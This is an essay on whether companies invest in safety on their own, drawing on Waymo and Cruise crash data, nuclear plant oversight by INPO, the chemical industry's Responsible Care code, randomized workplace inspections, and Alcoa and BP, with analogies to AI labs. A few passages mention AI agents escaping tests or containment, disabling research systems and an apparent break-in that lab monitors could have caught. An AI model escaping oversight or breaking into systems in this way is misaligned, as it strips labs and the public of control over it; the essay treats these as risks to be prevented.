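Waymo's researchers have compared its driverless cars with human drivers several times. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their first two large studies, which covered 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, also worked with Waymo to count liability claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

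| Research | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 | 7.1 million | Published human crash rates | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims, adjusted for zip code | 92% in injury claims, 88% in property claims |
| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | 222 billion miles of driving in the same places | 81% in injury crashes, 68% in crashes people would report to police |
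| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Local drivers on surface streets | 95% in serious-injury crashes, 82% in injury crashes |

Robotaxis are new cars, and new cars crash less, so Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent models that have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property claims.

The 82% figure depends partly on an adjustment for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. To account for them, Waymo raised the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less common, and that comparison uses no adjustment.

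The IIHS analysis deserves the most weight because IIHS has no stake in Waymo. IIHS reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to police, which left 64 involving driverless Waymos. Waymo's worst result was in Austin, where it had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. In San Francisco it had 35% fewer. By Waymo's own count, it had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because many of the crashes IIHS counted injured nobody.

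Crash counts also leave out some of the problems robotaxis cause. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and such incidents rarely appear in federal data. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where the company had its worst problems of 2026.

### Growth and recalls in 2026

By the spring of 2026 Waymo was no longer a slow company. It was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week and aiming for a million, techyes.pages.dev reports. In August California let it expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of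 robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's faults also accumulated. In May it suspended service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, two weeks after recalling its cars for driving into floodwater. The next day it took its cars off freeways in four areas (SFist, 2026). It then recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones, its sixth fleet recall (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier recall of 3,067 cars worked, because the cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

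Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year, but the fix had failed. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every other state, though the order did not require it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

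Nobody can yet say whether Waymo's newer rivals do better. After GM's exit, Tesla is the only comparable carmaker still competing. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so it could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. "Where ADS Crashes Differ" instead compares the types of crash each company has, which covers every company but cannot show how often any of them crashes. A careless rival therefore has a reason not to disclose its mileage.

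### How much of the difference was safety?

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise directly, using San Francisco records that include minor crashes. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles, slightly below the study's human benchmark. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 once it began full service, well above the benchmark. This fourfold gap is hard to explain by any differences in the streets and hours the two companies drove.

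Cruise's disaster was partly bad luck. A human driver's car knocked the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, and it could have been a Waymo. But the crash rates and mileage imply roughly 45 crashes for Cruise and 14 for Waymo. If serious incidents arise in proportion to ordinary crashes, about three in four would involve a Cruise, so Cruise was more likely to have the first disaster. Waymo, for its part, was lucky that its cars hit no one when they entered the closed section of Route 101.

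Disclosure probably mattered as much as the collision. Cruise was fined for lying, and the accusation that it had hidden the dragging turned a bad accident into a confrontation with several agencies. California might have suspended a completely candid Cruise too, because the car had done something no competent driver would do. But a candid company would have had a much better chance of returning quickly. In 2026 the DMV restricted the part of Waymo's service that had gone wrong and let surface-street rides continue, which suggests as much. Nobody had been hurt in the November incidents, though, so the cases aren't equal.

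GM closed Cruise for other reasons. It cited the time and money Cruise would need to grow, and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", which largely meant Waymo. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that building and running a robotaxi business took "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024)). Alphabet kept funding Waymo. Waymo had also started about seven years before GM invested in Cruise, and a company that starts first can test for longer and still be first to market. Cruise had to hurry to catch up, much as the trailing players in the mock race chose unsafe development.

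Ignoring these advantages would give Waymo too much credit, but safety was still a necessary part of the outcome.

 

Alphabet could fund Waymo through years of testing, but Waymo would still have had to take its cars off the road if they had crashed as often as Cruise's.

### What a permit is worth

The main benefit of safety to Waymo itself is permission to operate. If liability claims against human drivers cost 10 cents a mile and Waymo avoids 90% of them, it saves about $18 million a year at its 2026 pace of roughly 200 million miles a year. If its 500,000 weekly rides bring in $20 each, a two-week suspension would lose it $20 million in sales, more than it saves on claims in a year. Cruise's suspension lasted months, while most of its costs continued.

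Waymo got this benefit from its safety work without any agreement with Cruise, so in that sense it acted alone, but it did depend on a regulator. Without the DMV, Cruise could have kept carrying passengers after October 2023, and Waymo would have had to rely on riders comparing crash rates that most companies don't publish.

Four conditions made this possible. People can see a car crash, they can tell whose car it was, researchers can measure crash rates quickly, and a regulator can stop the service. AI products meet them unevenly:

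| Product or risk | Visible harm? | Traceable to one firm? | Quickly measured? | Can a regulator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ordinary crashes | Yes, by suspending a permit |
| Business chatbot that gives wrong answers | If someone checks | To the business, less often to the lab | Yes, but results depend on the questions | Rarely |
| Chatbot that flatters vulnerable users | Often only after a crisis | Yes, through chat logs | Slowly | Courts can order changes |
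| Model that helps a criminal attack | The attack is, the model's part may not be | Rarely | No | Sometimes, as with Fable 5 |
| Agent that escapes a test | Victims may not notice | Mainly through the lab's own records | Poorly | Powers are new or disputed |

The most dangerous AI risks differ most from robotaxi risks in how hard they are to measure. If accidents happen independently and a company has had none, it can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below a benchmark once it has operated long enough to expect three accidents at the benchmark rate. By Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash are enough. Waymo's fleet drove that far in less than four weeks in early 2026. Showing in the same way that a lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1% would take 300 years without one.

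Giving a regulator the power to stop a model therefore isn't enough to give AI labs the incentive Waymo has. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, officials had no measure like a crash rate for comparing the model with its rivals. A lab in that position gets permission by convincing officials that it is careful, which may not require the work that prevents accidents.

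## Nuclear plants, chemical firms and workplaces

Waymo outlasted Cruise for several reasons besides safety, and comparing two companies can't fully separate the effect of safety from the others. Researchers studying older industries have had much larger samples: about a hundred nuclear reactors, some 3,600 chemical plants, and 818 Californian workplaces, half of which were randomly chosen for a safety inspection.

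### Reactors without guaranteed prices

Most American nuclear reactors once belonged to utilities that charged regulated prices based on their costs. When electricity markets opened to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

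Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the two halves of the industry before and after the sales:

> effect of a sale = change at sold reactors − change at reactors that stayed regulated

Suppose unsafe events fell from 2.0 to 1.2 a year at sold reactors and from 1.8 to 1.3 at the others. That is a fall of 0.8 at sold reactors and 0.5 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is a fall of 0.3. The remaining 0.5 reflects changes that affected every plant, such as new rules or better equipment. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

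She looked at fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in a reactor's power. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. The sold reactors also produced much more electricity, over 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year according to research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram. Reactors that run for more hours have more chances for something to go wrong, so even an unchanged safety record would have been a good result.

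Hausman thinks the new owners improved maintenance because an idle reactor lost them a lot of money. A finished nuclear plant costs little to run compared with a coal or gas plant, so most of the price of each extra unit of electricity was profit. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes $20 on each megawatt-hour, a day's outage costs its owner $480,000. A regulated utility had less to lose, because its prices were based on its costs.

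The safety result has not held up well. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns. The effect of a sale became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, *Comment* (2019). The increase in output is better supported. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found it again with additional years of data. So there is decent evidence that reactors under competitive pressure produced more without becoming noticeably less safe, but only weak evidence that they became safer.

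### When one repair does two jobs

Suppose a worn valve could force the reactor in the example to shut down for 20 days, and replacing it would lower the annual chance of that shutdown by ten percentage points. The new valve would save an average of $960,000 a year in lost profit. If it costs $4 million, it would pay for itself in a little over four years, and any reduction in accident risk would come at no extra cost.

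The owner has much less financial reason to maintain a pump that would cool the reactor only in an emergency. The plant can sell just as much electricity with that pump broken, unless a regulator shuts it down until the pump works. Hausman's explanation therefore depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and she warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. Longer reviews may have caught more faults, but companies that put up with them may also have differed in other ways.

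Production and safety also conflict when an operator has to decide whether to stop. An engineer who hears a strange vibration can recommend an inspection, but the inspection will cost $480,000 a day and the vibration may be harmless. A plant due to close in two years would recover less than half the cost of the new valve, and Hausman suggests that an owner in that position might skip repairs. BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea, where a gas line ruptured in 2003, shows how this can happen. *Changing Business as Usual*, from the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, reports that an engineer who was there told the commission that BP was preparing to sell the depleted field and running it at minimum cost. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode, and paid a $290,000 fine.

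An owner's incentive to prevent accidents falls furthest short when the accident would be a catastrophe. Federal law limits what nuclear companies must pay outsiders after an accident. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) put the coverage plants had to carry at about $660 million. If an accident did $66 billion of damage to outsiders, that coverage would pay for 1% of it.

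For a lab acting alone, containment that stops agents from disabling the lab's research systems is like the valve, because the lab loses working time without it. A misuse filter is more like the emergency pump. The model runs just as well without one, so the filter is worth the money to the lab mainly if somebody can stop it from selling an unfiltered model.

### Hostages of one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged every company with a nuclear plant. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) notes that regulators had not approved a new US plant since the accident. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, said the utilities had realised that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (NEI, 1999). By December 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)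 to inspect its own members.

*Changing Business as Usual* reports that a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other companies' plants, inspects each site for two weeks every two years. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reads out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 means the plant has to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

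Weak plants face pressure from insurers and regulators as well as embarrassment. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the industry's insurer reads the inspection reports, and that suspension from INPO would make it harder for a utility to get insurance. INPO has never had to suspend anyone. INPO also tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems. It had done so twice by 2000, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The blogger Devanney gives most of the credit to insurance, because federal law makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at any reactor is expensive enough. This mutual insurance already gave them a financial reason to inspect one another.

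The plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures. Every American operator has belonged to INPO since it was founded, so there is no outside group to compare against, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from tougher regulation, new owners or experience.

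INPO costs little compared with the losses it may prevent. Its 2007 budget of $81.6 million came to about $785,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors, less than two days of lost profit in the example above. But a utility that hired equally good inspectors on its own would still have been exposed to losses from a meltdown at another company's plant.

INPO's universal membership also limits what Hausman's study can show about a firm acting alone. The reactors that changed hands faced competition, but the NRC and INPO still oversaw them. The study therefore covers how owners maintained plants under regular inspection, and it can't show whether owners in a competitive market would be careful without it.

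Other industries would have trouble copying INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* says the oil industry has many more companies, more varied technology and executives who worry about giving away trade secrets. AI has only a few frontier labs, which makes a similar body easier to organise, but they compete much harder than regulated utilities did. Competitors can still share safety information, as INPO's members continued to do after electricity markets opened. New companies may be harder to bring in. INPO's Jeff Place says it has had little contact with some designers of new reactors, many of whom make very small ones, and that developers want to protect their intellectual property (Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

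### A code without inspectors

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans' confidence in chemical companies fell throughout the 1980s, and pollsters found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied industry codes, finds that trade associations regulate their members' environmental practices only in industries the public distrusts. The American chemical industry's association began doing so in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

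Members had to adopt ten principles and over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" (quoted in King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear operator, 27 in 2007 | About 130 to 160 chemical companies |
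| Who checked them | Visiting teams, every two years | The companies themselves |
| Who saw the results | Other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC | The trade association |
| Consequence of persistent failure | Pressure from peers, trouble getting insurance, possible shutdown | Expulsion in theory, though the association had expelled nobody |

King and Lenox used government pollution records from 1987 to 1996 to see whether the programme worked. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size making the same kind of product.

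Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, as they might have if the worst polluters had joined to learn from the best. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care made no detectable difference to its members' pollution. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

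Responsible Care began largely because of an accident, so pollution is an imperfect measure of its effect. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership reduced accidents. Because companies choose whether to join, a simple comparison of members and non-members could mislead. They therefore relied on differences in pressure from pollution regulators, which makes companies more likely to join but, they assume, does not otherwise affect accidents. That assumption is debatable, because companies under such pressure may also take better care of their storage tanks. Any resulting drop in accidents would then be wrongly attributed to Responsible Care.

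By 2000 the association was moving Responsible Care towards outside verification, and King later reported that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*). This fits his and Lenox's original argument that a voluntary code needs informed outsiders who can check compliance and impose penalties. The White House Accord has no penalties either, but it calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, which Responsible Care lacked for its first decade.

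### What one firm's accident costs its rivals

Barnett and King measured shared reputation with an event study that tracked share prices for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The company responsible lost about 1.4% of its value after an average accident, which injured three or four employees, and a further 2.6% if an employee died.

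An accident at one company also lowered the value of others in the same line of business. The average loss was about 0.3% before Bhopal, about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible afterwards. Barnett and King also cite research on car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall.

Suppose an industry has 11 companies worth $5 billion each, and an accident costs the company responsible 1.4% of its value and each of the others 1.1%. The responsible company loses $70 million and its ten rivals lose a total of $550 million, so it bears only 11% of the industry's loss. It would refuse to spend $200 million to prevent the accident, even though doing so would leave the industry $420 million better off. These figures exclude harm to people outside the industry. The same arithmetic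 would apply to AI labs if an agent escaping from one lab reduced the value of all of them.

Responsible Care seems to have shrunk this spillover without making its members cleaner. Barnett and King found that the benefit came from accidents at member companies doing less harm to the rest of the industry. They think communication explains this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond when something went wrong. One city manager said that visiting an Exxon plant eased his fears about it, mainly because the company had been open with him.

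The result gives two reasons to doubt that a shared reputation will make companies safer. Members were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members, so a company could benefit without joining. And if an accident at one company no longer hurts the others, they have less reason to insist that it be careful. An agreement among AI labs could calm the public in the same way, leaving each lab with even less reason to inspect its rivals.

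The share-price evidence has limits. Accidents and the other factors Barnett and King measured explained only 1–2% of the variation in returns, and many things besides Responsible Care changed between 1984 and 1990. They found no clear sign that memories of Bhopal had faded over that time. They take no position on whether losses of this size led companies to create the programme, but they think companies worried about what a larger accident could do to their market value.

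### Inspections by lottery

Workplace inspectors usually go where someone has complained or been hurt. This makes the effect of inspections hard to measure, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year whether or not an inspector visits. California's safety agency also inspected some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one.

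Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. The average injury therefore cost about 19% less, which suggests that the inspections prevented some serious injuries or made them less severe. Levine and colleagues detected no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of staying in business.

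Most of the inspected firms' competitors presumably did not get a random inspection at the same time, so each firm improved its safety more or less alone. The inspected firms lost no detectable business to rivals that had not improved, although the coordination argument implies that they should have been at a disadvantage. However, the changes were probably small. An inspector may require a guard on a saw, which costs a factory far less than a year's delay would cost a frontier lab.

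The study does not prove that the changes were profitable. Suppose a firm with $10 million in sales spends $100,000 a year on workers' compensation. A 26% saving would be $26,000. If new equipment and training cost $40,000 a year, the firm loses $14,000, or 0.14% of its sales. A comparison of 818 workplaces could easily miss an effect that small. Levine said inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but a full account would have to subtract what employers spent to comply.

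Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers, was unimpressed for a different reason. He says in the trade-press article *The evidence is in* that enforcement is supposed to reduce injuries, and that it would have been a bigger story if it had no effect. He has a point about injuries, but he could not have assumed that the firms would show no loss of jobs or sales.

### Why nobody had fixed it already

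If the changes did pay for themselves, firms may have waited for an inspector partly because the benefit is nearly invisible to any single manager. At a workplace with 50 employees and two injuries a year, a 9% reduction prevents one injury every five or six years. The manager sees the bill for the safety equipment immediately but could work there for a decade without noticing that the equipment had helped. Levine and colleagues could see the effect because they compared hundreds of workplaces.

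Managers also have limited time, and they must weigh a modest saving on insurance against filling orders and hiring staff. Part of the benefit goes to the workers, who would otherwise lose earnings. An inspector knows of hazards that the firm may not have recognised, and can threaten a fine for ignoring them.

Large companies also ignore apparent savings. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes how an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, helped the chemical company Dow cut toxic emissions by 37% and save $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and none agreed to try something similar. They may have doubted that they would save as much as Dow, or not wanted environmentalists examining their factories. But since all 65 turned down the kind of project that had saved Dow money, a lab's failure to adopt a safeguard is poor evidence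 that the safeguard would lose money.

Inspectors can therefore help even when a safeguard would be worthwhile for a company acting alone, which the coordination argument leaves out. They can make managers look for a problem they had missed, and embedded evaluators might do the same for AI labs. OpenAI, for instance, already had monitors that would have caught the Hugging Face break-in, but had not run them on the relevant tests.

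### Alcoa and BP

People who want to persuade executives that safety is profitable usually cite Alcoa, the American aluminium company. When Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987, he announced that worker safety would be his first priority, which surprised investors who had expected to hear about profits. Over the next 13 years, injuries fell sharply and profits rose. The usual explanation is that investigating every injury forced managers to learn how their factories really worked, which also helped them fix waste and delays. This is plausible because the same fix can improve both safety and production, as when a reactor's owner replaces a worn valve.

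But nobody knows how Alcoa would have done without the safety campaign. O'Neill changed much else about the company, the American economy boomed for most of the 1990s, and an executive able to reduce injuries may simply have been good at running factories. The story is also famous because it ended well. A company that put safety first and then went bankrupt would not become a famous example, so a collection of such stories would suggest that safety pays even if it usually didn't. California's random draw avoided both problems because it picked the workplaces before anyone knew how they would turn out.

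BP could have told a similar story in early 2010. Its sustainability review for 2009 reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. That April, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had already killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in 2005.

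*Changing Business as Usual* explains the contrast by separating two kinds of safety. Occupational safety protects individual workers from slips, sprains and other everyday injuries. Process safety keeps dangerous materials under control through sound design, maintenance and hazard analysis. BP measured and rewarded occupational safety, and its injury figures improved. Meanwhile it cut the budget at Texas City, where much of the equipment was in disrepair. The equipment behind the explosion dated from the 1950s. BP had considered eliminating it in 2002 but decided not to, partly because of cost.

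An executive who relied on BP's injury figures before the Texas City explosion would have seen no reason to replace the equipment there. A lab could make the same mistake by treating fewer wrong answers or customer complaints as evidence that its agents will stay contained. Everyday faults are frequent enough to count and annoying enough to fix, so a company acting alone can see whether its spending on them works.
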